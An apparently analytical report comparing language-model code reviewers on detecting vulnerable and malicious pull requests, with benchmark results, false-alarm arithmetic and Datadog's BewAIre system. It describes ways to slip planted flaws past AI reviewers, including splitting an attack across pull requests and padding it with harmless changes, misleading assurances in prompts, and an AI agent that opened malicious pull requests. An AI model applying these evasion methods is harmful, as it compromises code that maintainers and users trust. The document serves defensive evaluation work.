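GPT-5.5 led on pull requests and Sonnet on repositories. Opus 4.7, which ranks above Sonnet in Anthropic's range, came last on both. The revised prompts made little difference. GPT-5.5's improvement on pull requests amounts to two more cases, and the researchers had no separate cases to check whether the new prompts helped.

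With the original prompts, neither gap between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.07 on pull requests and 0.29 on repositories). The gap shifts by 30 points from one task to the other. If the models' relative performance were the same on both tasks, a shift that large would occur about 4% of the time, on a rough calculation that treats the two sets of cases as independent. This suggests that their relative performance depends on the task, but Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri made several comparisons and rightly treat most of them as exploratory.

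Opus's poor result is harder to attribute to chance. Its gap to GPT-5.5 on pull requests has a p-value of 0.001, the only one of the seven reported comparisons that remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper does not report a test of Sonnet against Opus on repositories, but applying the same method to their counts (35 of 49 for Sonnet and 18 of 49 for Opus) gives a p-value of about 0.0006.

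Opus often stopped before looking at much. On 12 of the 40 pull requests, it opened no files, ran no searches and returned an empty report. These were mostly small diffs, such as a changed parameter, a new feature flag or an edited configuration file. Opus averaged 5.8 tool calls per pull request, compared with 11.2 for GPT-5.5 and 25.3 for Sonnet. All three models made roughly two to three times as many calls in the repository task, where the prompt required them to search the whole codebase.

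Airbnb's production prompt may have encouraged Opus 4.7 to stop early. Its instructions were to consider only problems the change had introduced, to report nothing below a confidence of 0.7, and to miss a theoretical problem rather than raise a false alarm. Yang and colleagues instructed Claude models to report any plausible failure. In their test, the newer Opus 5.5 also wrote less than every other model but was among the best, so a short review isn't necessarily a bad one. It is unclear how much of Opus 4.7's result at Airbnb came from the model and how much from the prompt.

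Sonnet failed differently on pull requests, where it explored the code thoroughly but often didn't see what an attacker could do. In one case, both Sonnet and GPT-5.5 examined code that bypassed an authorization check. Sonnet called the code unconventional, while GPT-5.5 concluded that anyone could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user without logging in. Sonnet's mistake resembles the one in PRWeaver's "trust this browser" case.

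Searching widely helped Sonnet when it reviewed repositories. In three cases, the program loaded a data file in a way that lets the file's author run code, which is a well-known mistake. GPT-5.5 opened the file with the mistake each time but reported nothing, while Sonnet searched for the pattern by name and flagged it.

All three models consistently missed some types of flaw. They had trouble with business rules, resource exhaustion, and data that had to be followed through several services. They also missed vulnerable versions of outside packages and the exposure of fields that Airbnb treats as internal. A stronger model may not help with those last two, because the code doesn't contain the information needed to spot them.

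### How much 40 cases can show

A detection rate from a small test is imprecise even if the test is otherwise perfect. For a rate p measured on n cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For GPT-5.5 on Airbnb's pull requests and GPT-6 sol on SecPRBench, this gives:

1.96 × √(0.525 × 0.475 / 40) ≈ 0.155, or about 15 points either way

1.96 × √(0.762 × 0.238 / 265) ≈ 0.051, or about 5 points either way

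The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. That is a lot of work for a company that builds a test from its own code.

The margin of error on the difference between two models is wider than on either model's rate, because both rates are uncertain. GPT-5.5's lead over Sonnet on pull requests is 20 points, give or take 21, so it may not be real. Sol's lead over luna is 21 points, give or take 8. These margins treat the two models' results as independent, but both models reviewed the same changes. A test that counts only the flaws one model caught and the other missed can therefore detect smaller differences. Yang and colleagues used such a test.

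These margins cover only chance differences in which flaws ended up in the test. They do not cover variation between runs, and both studies ran each model once per case. In the Juice Shop test, dcairo found that Haiku and Sonnet each caught between 79% and 93% of the same 14 flaws over four runs. That is a difference of two flaws, which would move a result at Airbnb by five points. The margins also do not cover differences between codebases. SecPRBench measures its eight models quite precisely on C, C++ and Rust, but a team with a Java web service may learn more from Airbnb's rough figures.

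### The newest models

Published tests are behind the newest models. Nobody seems to have published how often Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 det ​ect vulnerabilities in pull requests, and SecPRBench included no Google models. Its middle-tier results are also slightly dated, since OpenAI now sells GPT-6.2 Sol at the same token price as the GPT-6 Sol that Yang and colleagues tested.

The closest evidence for Fable 5.2 comes from Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model but looser safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested whether models could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, so the more expensive model missed a little over half as many. Opus 5.5 still beat the previous version of the higher-tier model,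 Mythos 5.1, which found 78.3% according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. The older Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable blocks, so Fable could do worse than Mythos as a reviewer if its safeguards misclassified a review as an attack.

Models have improved quickly on a smaller Anthropic test, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Anthropic gave nine models the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, all accidental. A model got credit for a bug if it produced an input that made the faulty and repaired programs behave differently. Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15.

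Memory explains part of this improvement. Opus 5 and later models could recall most of the bugs published before 2025 without seeing any code. But on the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, so Mythos 5.2 also seems better at finding unfamiliar bugs.

Mythos 5, an earlier version, found 11 of the 21 bugs when it had to work out which rule the code was supposed to follow, and 20 when Anthropic supplied the rule. This fits the many wrong diagnoses in SecPRBench, where models looked in the right place but did not identify what the code had to guarantee. However, the models in Anthropic's test searched whole programs and could try up to 1,000 inputs per run, unlike an ordinary pull-request reviewer.

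The closest evidence for OpenAI's top tier is a vendor's own test of general bugs, most of which may not be security flaws. CodeRabbit's *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra caught about 4% more labelled bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol and 22% more than Opus 5. These gains are relative, so catching 52 bugs instead of 50 would be a 4% gain. On harder reviews that involved several files, the gains were 20% and 33%. As in SecPRBench, the stronger model helped most when the flaw was hard to find.

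## Which design choices change what the same model catches?

A model's detection rate depends heavily on how the review is set up. In one test, GPT-5.5 identified 27% of vulnerabilities from the diff alone and 75% after researchers added the relevant code from elsewhere in the repository. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 50–60% of planted flaws when it reviewed each pull request separately, but 16–22% when it reviewed the same pull requests together. Changing the review tool raised or lowered detection rates by roughly 10 points. Adding reviewers also helps, but much less than one would expect from their individual detection rates.

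### Code outside the diff

A reviewer needs to see the code that makes a change dangerous, and that code may not be in the diff. For each case in MalPR-Bench, Chen and colleagues recorded where the necessary evidence was: in the changed lines, elsewhere in the files the pull request touched, in another file connected by something like a function call, or in another file that merely does a similar job.

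CodeRabbit identified the target flaw in 16 of the 24 cases where the changed files contained all the evidence, but in none of the seven where some of the evidence was in other files. If the location of the evidence made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 0.2% of the time.

The two groups also differed in the type of flaw. Six of the seven outside-file cases involved a missing check, which CodeRabbit often failed to identify wherever the evidence was. Among missing-check cases, CodeRabbit caught 3 of 8 with evidence in the touched files and 0 of 6 with evidence outside them, according to the published labels, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). CodeRabbit doesn't disclose how it works, so it is unclear whether it failed to open the other files or opened them and missed their significance.

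PRGuard, the researchers' own reviewer, tries to fetch the relevant code before the model forms an opinion. It works in stages:

1. A conventional program collects code related to the change, such as functions that call it, places that use the same data, and similar functions that may contain a security check.
2. The model describes what changed and marks anything the code doesn't establish as unknown. It does not propose a vulnerability yet.
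3. PRGuard compares this description with a knowledge base of 21 flaw mechanisms, which the researchers derived from 14 separate cases. A match can tell it which further code to fetch. For a new page that downloads invoices as PDFs, it might fetch the existing invoice page, which checks ownership. PRGuard also makes a list of places to examine that does not depend on the knowledge base, in case the match is wrong.
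4. The model proposes possible vulnerabilities, stating what an attacker could do and what evidence is still missing.
5. In a separate call, the model tests each proposal against the code and validates, downgrades or rejects it. It can request missing definitions by name, up to eight in total.
6. Fixed rules set the verdict. PRGuard blocks the change if any proposal is validated, comments if one is only downgraded, and otherwise approves. The model then writes the review but can't change the verdict.

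PRGuard can describe a flaw correctly without blocking the change, because the rules in the last stage can downgrade a proposal so that it appears in the review only as a comment.

Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard with four amounts of evidence on the 19 incomplete repairs from project histories, whose flaws are accidental. V, I and E again stand for a blocking verdict, correct identification and sufficient evidence.

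| Evidence setting | GPT-5.5: V | I | E | DeepSeek v4-pro: V | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 9 | 13 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Touched files, direct callers and callees, knowledge base | 9 | 14 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| All collected code, no knowledge base | 12 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Full pipeline | 13 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 |

The full pipeline identified only one or two more flaws than the diff-only setting, but it supported many more of its diagnoses with the right code. Identification had little room to improve, because the changed lines held all the necessary evidence in 13 of the 19 cases. Some of the improvement in E may therefore have come from the checking stage rather than the extra code. Chen and colleagues changed several things between settings, so they don't credit the gain to any one of them.

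The difference was larger for missing checks. On 12 such cases, ten of which required reading code beyond the changed lines, GPT-5.5 blocked one change with the diff alone and six with the full pipeline. DeepSeek went from none to five. With the full pipeline, each model blocked at least one change for the wrong reason, but the diff alone was clearly inadequate for these flaws.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *VULCONTEXTBENCH*. They collected 111 commits that had accidentally introduced vulnerabilities and marked the code needed to understand each one. They asked GPT-5.5 whether each commit introduced a vulnerability and, if so, what it was. GPT-5.5 identified the vulnerability in 27.0% of samples when given only the diff, and in 75.1% when also given the marked code.

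This 48-point gain shows what a perfect search for relevant code might achieve. A real reviewer would gain less, because Li and colleagues selected the code with full knowledge of the vulnerability, so their choices gave clues about where to look. GPT-5.5 had also helped draft the selections, in separate sessions where it had the answer. Even with this help, GPT-5.5 failed to identify the vulnerability in a quarter of samples.

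A model with access to the whole repository may still miss the relevant code. Chen and colleagues let OpenAI's Codex agent search freely in seven cases, running each case twice. In four cases, the evidence was elsewhere in the files the change touched, and Codex identified three of the four targets. In the other three, the evidence was in code that had a similar role but no direct connection to the change. Codex blocked the change in four of the six runs on those cases but never identified the target. Seven hand-picked cases can't establish a rate, but they show that a reviewer may need to be told what kind of code to compare with the change.

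### Finding the code and using it

A model may open the relevant code without recognising its importance. In their main test, Li and colleagues gave seven models a repository and a diff, using the same prompt and harness. Each model explored the code, then submitted a verdict, an explanation and a list of supporting code. The researchers compared the code each model opened with the code it cited.

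| Model | Relevant code viewed | Relevant code cited | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.1% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.8% | 33.6% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.7% | 32.3% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4% | 13.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.3% | 12.9% | 46.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.1% | 8.9% | 17.1% |

Every model viewed most of the relevant code and cited less than half of what it had viewed, or in GPT-5.5's case about half. Viewing more code did not lead to better verdicts. Kimi K3 viewed the most and GPT-5.5 the least, yet GPT-5.5 was right much more often. (All 111 commits are vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would score 100% in the last column.)

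A good review can have a low citation rate because the researchers mostly marked whole functions as relevant. A precise report that cites three important lines of a long function therefore scores badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited only 13.6% of the relevant code but had the second-highest share of correct verdicts. The gap between viewed and cited code remains if we count only the lines that the later fix changed. GPT-5.5 viewed 77% of those lines and cited 50%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next viewed 88% and cited 18%.

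Models were worst at citing supporting code, the definitions and rules elsewhere that the vulnerable code depended on. On average, they cited 24% of it, compared with 62% of the code that introduced the vulnerability. This resembles the "trust this browser" case, in which a reviewer described the changed lines correctly but did not work out what they allowed an attacker to do. A tool that only retrieves more code would not fix that problem.

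### Reviewing many changes at once

In PRWeaver, Wang and colleagues tested whether harmless changes can hide a planted flaw. They split each of 208 attacks into several pull requests and placed genuine pull requests from the project's history between the pieces. A reviewer read either one pull request at a time or the whole series together. The table shows detection rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 in three review tools.

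| Review tool | Attack split, nothing added | 24 harmless pull requests added, reviewed separately | 24 harmless pull requests added, reviewed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | 60% | 50% | 16% |
| Claude Code | 71% | 60% | 22% |
| Copilot code review | 62% | 54% | 22% |

Detection was one to four points higher when an attack was split across several pull requests (first column) than when it arrived in one, probably because the reviewer had several chances to notice something. Adding 24 harmless pull requests lowered detection by 8 to 11 points when the model reviewed each pull request separately. When the model reviewed everything together, detection was 39 to 45 points lower than for the attack alone in one pull request.

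The researchers do not identify the cause. A model may overlook important lines in a long input, or it may report only the few problems that seem most serious. The separate reviews also used much more computation, because a typical attack had three pieces and so took about 27 reviews instead of one. Nobody tested whether a combined review would do as well with 27 times as long, or counted the false alarms from the 27 separate reviews.

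Most review products already read one pull request at a time, so the result mainly applies to audits of a whole release and to teams that merge large batches of work. It also supports splitting up large diffs, as Datadog does.

Harmless code inside the same pull request can also hide an attack. When Wang and colleagues combined each piece of a split attack with a genuine change, Haiku's detection rates were 11 to 14 points lower than for the split attack alone. The researchers also wrote the description to make the whole change sound reasonable, so this test can't separate its effect from that of the extra code.

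Size seems to matter less among ordinary pull requests. In SecPRBench, by Yang and colleagues, every model did worse on changes that touched more than five files, but the number of changed lines was only weakly associated with detection. In the Airbnb test by Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, all three models did better on the repository task even though they had more code to search, but the prompt for that task also demanded a more thorough search.

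Access to the project's history helps a little. In a test with 16 harmless pull requests added, Wang and colleagues disabled the commands for inspecting earlier changes but left the current code visible. Haiku's detection rate fell from 55% to 44% in OpenCodeReview, from 65% to 61% in Claude Code and from 56% to 52% in Copilot. A four-point gap is only about eight attacks, so the last two differences could be due to chance. The earlier, merged pieces of the attack were still in the current code, which may be why hiding the history did not lower detection further.

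### The same model in different tools

When each attack was contained in a single pull request, Haiku 4.5 caught 56% of PRWeaver's flaws when run in OpenCodeReview, 61% in Copilot and 67% in Claude Code. This 11-point range is almost as large as the 12-point gain from replacing Haiku with Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, so a team could lose most of the benefit of a better model by choosing a worse tool. The three tools differ in prompts, search functions and limits, and it's unclear from this test which of these differences mattered.

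A harness designed for security isn't necessarily better at catching vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues compared two security-focused harnesses with ordinary coding harnesses on how well they caught accidental flaws, keeping the model and its reasoning effort the same.

| | GPT-5.6 sol, ordinary harness | GPT-5.6 sol, Codex Security | Opus 5.5, ordinary harness | Opus 5.5, Defending Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
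| Detection rate | 55.8% | 47.5% | 73.8% | 81.5% |
| Findings per flawed change | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Cost per scan | $0.74 (mean) | $3.74 (mean) | $0.35 (median) | $3.65 (median) |

On SecPRBench, OpenAI's Codex Security plugin cost five times as much as the ordinary harness and caught fewer flaws. It missed 31 flaws that the ordinary harness caught, and for 21 of them it returned an empty report. Missing more flaws could be reasonable if the plugin also raised far fewer false alarms, but SecPRBench doesn't measure those. The researchers also turned off the plugin's ability to delegate work to other agents, so a customer's results could differ.

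Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised the detection rate by 7.7 points on the 260 cases it completed, at about ten times the cost. It caught all ten concurrency flaws in SecPRBench, while no model in an ordinary harness caught more than six. On median costs, the extra detections come to:

260 × ($3.65 − $0.35) / 20 extra flaws ≈ $43 per extra flaw

That is expensive compared with the $2.80 or so per extra flaw for switching from GPT-6 luna to GPT-6 sol.

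Defending Code also produced more than three times as many findings but was no better at putting the right one first. At most 54.6% of its reports listed the target flaw first, the same upper limit as for Opus in the ordinary harness. Part of its advantage therefore comes from reporting more possible flaws, which someone then has to check.

### Asking for security problems

Telling human reviewers to look for security problems raised their detection rate from 12% to 54% in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues. Nobody seems to have published a similar test for models, one that gives a model the same pull requests and varies only whether the prompt mentions security or malicious intent. The prompting strategy had a large effect on detection of openly malicious packages, but those prompts all asked about malware.

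Melo and colleagues asked models to review pull requests that each deliberately reintroduced a known vulnerability, but their prompt never mentioned security. On use-after-free flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the change and identified the security problem only 30% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 20% of the time. The models often described the memory error correctly but did not say what an attacker could do with it. Asking about security would probably have improved these figures, but the researchers did not test such a prompt.

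The evidence is better on whether a hint helps a model that is already looking for vulnerabilities. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 files with accidental vulnerabilities and 250 repaired files. All the prompts set the same task, but some were neutral, some suggested that the code might be vulnerable, and some asserted that it was free of a specific type of vulnerability. Each cell below gives the share of vulnerable files flagged, then the share of repaired files flagged.

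| Model | Neutral | "Might be vulnerable" | "Free of this vulnerability" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97% / 97% | 98% / 98% | 4% / 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% / 93% | 94% / 91% | 79% / 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 95% | 96% / 96% | 54% / 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68% / 68% | 44% / 43% | 9% / 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% / 96% | 98% / 96% | 76% / 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% / 88% | 96% / 91% | 89% / 71% |

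Telling the models that the code might be vulnerable did not help any of them. Most already flagged nearly every file, so they had little room to improve, and Claude 3.5 Haiku became less likely to flag anything. Their high detection rates are weak evidence of skill, since the models flagged almost as many repaired files. When the researchers checked the correct flags under the neutral prompt, they found that 46% to 71%, depending on the model, described a problem unrelated to the actual vulnerability.

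The false assurance made every model flag fewer files, but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 became better at telling vulnerable files from repaired ones. For Sonnet, the gap between the rates at which it flagged vulnerable and repaired files grew from about 2 percentage points to 21. This may be because the assurance named the type of vulnerability, which gave the models a specific flaw to check for, or because models under pressure to call code safe flag only the clearest problems. In either case, the prompt changed the models' threshold for flagging a file as well as the number of flaws they caught.

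In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Celik (2026) found a similar problem in eight models by keeping the code fixed and varying what the prompt said about the code's author, the purpose of the task and earlier analysis. Every model was susceptible to these changes, and models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without identifying the real flaw. A prompt that warns of malicious intent could likewise lead a model to block more code without diagnosing it any better.

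Instructions are also a weak defence against false information. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions with accidental flaws, along with notes from an analysis program about which safety checks were present. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points. False notes that a missing check was present lowered detection by 11 points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False notes that a check was missing did much less harm, because the models tended to look for the check.

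Liu and Gao then tried several ways to make models more sceptical. The best instruction, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, worked on the first set of functions but not on new ones. They also tried a separate call that checked each note against the code and then showed the model which notes were wrong. This raised accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs of functions. With a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

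The code samples were single functions, but the result matters for pull requests too, because a malicious author can put similar assurances in a description or comment. It also gives some support to PRGuard's separate checking stage, which Chen and colleagues did not test on its own.

### Combining several reviewers

If one reviewer misses a flaw, another might catch it. Together, the eight models in SecPRBench found 242 of the 265 flaws (91.3%), while the best single model, Grok 4.6, found 78.1%.

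That is far more than their individual results would suggest. If the models' misses were independent, the chance of all eight missing a flaw would be the product of their miss rates:

0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 × 0.260 × 0.408 × 0.442 × 0.445 × 0.675 ≈ 0.00019

The expected number of flaws missed by every model would then be 265 × 0.00019 ≈ 0.05, so almost certainly none of the 265 would be missed by all of them. The actual number was more than 400 times the expected one.

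The calculation fails because some flaws are hard for every model. Suppose half of all flaws are easy, so that each reviewer misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 90%. Each reviewer then misses 50% overall. Multiplying the overall rates for eight reviewers gives 0.5⁸, or 0.4%. But the reviewers really miss:

½ × 0.1⁸ + ½ × 0.9⁸ ≈ 21.5%

Nearly all of this comes from the hard flaws. The reviewers in this example have trouble with the same flaws, even though their misses on any particular flaw are independent. If each of n reviewers misses a given flaw with probability q, and q varies between flaws, then the average of qⁿ is greater than the nth power of the average q. Multiplying their average miss rates therefore understates the joint miss rate, by a factor that grows with every added reviewer.

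Difficulty may not be the only cause. Yang and colleagues note that the models may share training data, that some of the reference descriptions may be too hard to match, and that the judge may have made the same mistake on several reports. For nearly all of the 23 flaws, at least four models reported findings, so the models did not simply ignore them. Thirteen of the flaws were logic errors, and nine were in the V8 JavaScript engine.

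The Defending Code harness, using Opus 5.5, reviewed 22 of the 23 and caught six, which would bring the combined total to 248 of 265. But each of those six reports contained 14 to 32 findings, so a developer would have had to read many other claims to find the right one.

Most of the benefit of combining the eight models came from three of them. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 together found 238 flaws, and the other five models added only four. Running all three cost $8.79 per change, compared with $0.60 for GPT-6 sol alone. The 36 flaws gained by adding the other two models to GPT-6 sol therefore cost about $60 each, even in a test where every change is flawed. The three models also produced almost ten findings per change, including duplicates.

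The second reviewer can be the same model in a different harness. Opus 5.5 found 192 of the 260 flaws in the ordinary harness, 212 in Defending Code, and 223 (86%) across the two combined. Adding GPT-5.6 sol to GPT-6 sol in the same harness raised the total only from 202 to 206. Some of Opus's gain may come from having a second try. Yang and colleagues did not run the same model twice in the same harness, a comparison that would show whether a team should pay for a different reviewer or run its existing one again.

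## How many false alarms come with the detections?

The false alarm rate varies widely between reviewers. Datadog reports that its own system, BewAIre, wrongly flags about 3 in 10,000 harmless pull requests, while Chen and colleagues' PRGuard blocked about 1 in 10 harmless controls. Malicious changes are so rare that even BewAIre's rate probably produces many more false alarms than real ones. But for a company with 10,000 harmless pull requests a week, that would mean about three false alarms, which an engineer can check, whereas PRGuard's rate would produce about 1,000, too many for anyone to check properly.

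### How Datadog reduced BewAIre's false alarms

The figures for BewAIre come from Datadog, which also offers the system to its customers. The model gives a verdict and a written explanation for each pull request. Lamb and colleagues found that it did well on small changes but worse on very large ones.

BewAIre therefore splits a large diff into pieces, and splits those again if necessary. It cuts between files where possible, otherwise at a line break, and in the middle of a line only as a last resort. The model judges each piece in turn, and the most severe verdict applies to the whole pull request, so BewAIre flags the pull request even if the model calls only one piece out of seven malicious.

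This rule helps to catch an attack buried in a large change, but it also gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm. If each piece had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance for a harmless pull request in seven pieces would be:

1 − 0.99⁷ ≈ 6.8%

Splitting could also hide an attack whose parts look suspicious only when read together.

Datadog's engineers spent several months on their hand-labelled test set. It contains real attacks and simulated ones, some written by people and some by language models. The simulated attacks steal credentials, alter build jobs or quietly widen permissions. The benign examples come from Datadog's own repositories and include safe changes that look risky. The team adds new examples every week.

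Early prototypes of BewAIre had a false-positive rate of more than 10%. Over six months, the engineers reduced it to below 0.03%. They described known false positives in the prompt and excluded some patterns they considered safe, such as demo environments. They also ran BewAIre for several months in "shadow mode", where it reviewed real pull requests without blocking them. Security staff marked each alert as true or false, and the engineers used these labels to adjust the prompt. Datadog's attack-simulation teams also tried to fool the system with deceptive code and with instructions addressed to the model.

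Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, almost all of them presumably harmless, so the improvement amounts to:

10,000 × 10% = 1,000 false alarms a week

10,000 × 0.03% = 3 false alarms a week

Lamb and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to better prompts and data, and found that switching between leading models mainly affected cost. But an attacker who learns of an exclusion, such as one for demo environments, could put malicious code there. Lamb and colleagues don't report whether detection fell along with the false alarms.

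### What the figures imply about detection

Lamb and colleagues give no overall detection rate, but they report a balanced accuracy of more than 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes that the reviewer correctly passes. It suits this task because a reviewer that called everything benign would have excellent ordinary accuracy but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. If the balanced accuracy and the false-positive rate come from the same data:

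0.935 = (detection rate + 0.9997) / 2

Detection rate = 2 × 0.935 − 0.9997 ≈ 87%

The detection rate is at least about 87%. The two figures probably come from different data, because the test set contains only hundreds of pull requests, and a single false alarm would put the false alarm rate above 0.1%. This hardly affects the result, because the detection rate would have to be at least 87% even with no false alarms on the test set, and higher with more.

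BewAIre also caught every malicious commit linked to known npm compromises in Datadog's malware collection. This perfect result is consistent with a lower overall detection rate, because the test set also includes subtler simulated attacks. But it is weak evidence that BewAIre would catch new attacks, because Lamb and colleagues don't say how many commits there were or whether the engineers had used them to tune the prompt. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that an updated BewAIre caught 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages in a later test.

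A company can measure false positives much more easily than missed attacks, because engineers investigate each alarm and learn whether it was real, but a missed attack raises no alarm. The 0.03% false positive figure could therefore be based on months of ordinary work, while any detection rate depends on how well the test attacks resemble real ones.

### If one change in 100,000 is malicious

Nobody knows what share of pull requests is malicious. Suppose it is one in 100,000, and that BewAIre has a detection rate of 87% and a false-positive rate of 0.03%. Ten million pull requests would then give:

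| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Harmless | 3,000 | 9,996,900 | 9,999,900 |

Precision = 87 / (87 + 3,000) ≈ 2.8%

About 3% of alarms would be real. At Datadog's volume, one malicious change would arrive roughly every ten weeks, along with about 30 false alarms.

More generally, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate:

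Precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When malicious changes are this rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than catching more attacks. Raising the detection rate from 87% to 100% would increase precision from 2.8% to 3.2%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current level would increase precision to about 22%.

Even a precision of 3% can be acceptable if there are few alarms. If each takes half an hour to investigate, three a week take 90 minutes, which is worth spending for a good chance of catching an attack on the company's code. A thousand alarms a week would take 500 hours, the full working time of about 12 engineers, who would investigate some 11,500 false alarms for every real one. In practice, they would start closing alarms after a glance and might dismiss the real one too.

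The base rate also differs between groups of pull requests. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) reports that an AI agent called hackerbot-claw opened two malicious pull requests in a public Datadog repository within 18 minutes in February 2026, and that BewAIre flagged both. Datadog receives dozens of pull requests from outsiders each week. If it received 50 a week, and those two were the only malicious ones in a year, the base rate among outsiders' pull requests would be 1 in 1,300. The same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 70%.

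A team could therefore let the reviewer flag code more readily in outside contributions than in its employees' work. That would not help against an attacker using an employee's stolen account.

### Checking a cheap model's alarms with a stronger one

By mid-2026, Datadog had split BewAIre's work between two models. A cheap model screens every change, and a stronger one investigates only the changes the cheap one flags. The stronger model can look up earlier commits, check whether a dependency's name imitates a popular package, and examine the author's account. In the hackerbot-claw case, it found that the account was seven days old and had no followers.

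Doutre and colleagues report that this arrangement raised accuracy on 690 test diffs from 97.4% to 99.86%, with the stronger model eliminating all 17 false alarms. These percentages correspond to 18 errors before the change and one after it, so each version apparently missed one attack.

The test produced 17 false alarms among 690 diffs, a rate of at least 2.5%, which is far above the 0.03% that Datadog had reported earlier. The test set may be harder than everyday work, since it deliberately includes harmless changes that look dangerous. It is also too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.03%. Even if all 690 diffs had been harmless and none had raised a false alarm, the true rate could still be about 0.4%, or some 40 false alarms a week at Datadog.

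Let d₁ and f₁ be the cheap model's detection and false-positive rates, and let d₂ and f₂ be the shares of its correct and false alarms that the stronger model confirms. For the whole system:

Detection rate = d₁ × d₂

False-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

As an invented example, suppose the cheap model flags 99% of malicious changes and 5% of harmless ones, and the stronger model then confirms 95% of the correct alarms and 1% of the false ones. Together, they would catch 94% of malicious changes and wrongly flag 0.05% of harmless ones.

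Screening packages with a cheap model first saves money. Datadog estimates that scanning a median-sized package costs about $0.025 if the cheap model clears 95% of packages, while the stronger model's investigation alone costs $0.17.

An attacker only has to get code past the cheap model, because the stronger one reviews only what the cheap one flags. Datadog therefore set the cheap model to flag code more readily. It still classified web addresses imitating Datadog's own as legitimate, so the engineers added a conventional check against a list of lookalike addresses.

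### PRGuard's false alarms

PRGuard blocked 5 of MalPR-Bench's 50 benign controls (10%) with GPT-5.5 and 4 (8%) with DeepSeek v4-pro. At 10,000 pull requests a week, those rates would mean about 1,000 and 800 false alarms. If one change in 100,000 were malicious, PRGuard would wrongly block about 14,700 changes with GPT-5.5, or 10,300 with DeepSeek, for each malicious change it blocked.

Fifty controls are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22% for GPT-5.5 and from 2% to 19% for DeepSeek, so the difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

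The controls are also unusual, because most or all are complete security fixes. They change permission checks and similar code, which a security reviewer has good reason to examine closely. PRGuard would probably block a smaller share of ordinary changes, but even a 2% rate would produce 200 false alarms a week.

PRGuard also looks for vulnerabilities that aren't malicious. If one change in 100 contained a vulnerability of any kind, about 6% of its blocks with GPT-5.5 would be correct. Precision was much higher, at 74%, when Chen and colleagues used PRGuard to search for unknown vulnerabilities in real projects. They narrowed about 890 candidate changes to about 80 before the review. PRGuard blocked 19 of these, and the researchers confirmed 14 of the problems in the source code. The filtering had presumably left a much higher share of vulnerable changes.

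### Skill and readiness to raise an alarm

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, measured how much changing the prompt affects how readily a model raises an alarm. The test used vulnerabilities written for it to resemble accidental ones, and no malicious code. AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes 9,695 scored samples. About half are vulnerable, and the rest look vulnerable but contain a protection that makes them safe. AWS gave 12 models a direct prompt and a "proof-of-exploit" prompt, which presumably asks the model to show how an attack would work.

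Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to separate skill from readiness to raise an alarm. Its measure of skill is:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the model can't distinguish vulnerable code from safe code. The table gives AWS's results for four models, with d′ calculated from the rates AWS published.

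| Model | Direct prompt: detection | False positives | d′ | Exploit prompt: detection | False positives | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 41.5% | 1.84 | 83.2% | 24.9% | 1.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.8% | 74.7% | 1.35 | 80.8% | 31.8% | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 92.5% | 0.93 | 76.9% | 58.6% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.5% | 81.0% | 1.29 | 66.4% | 10.1% | 1.70 |

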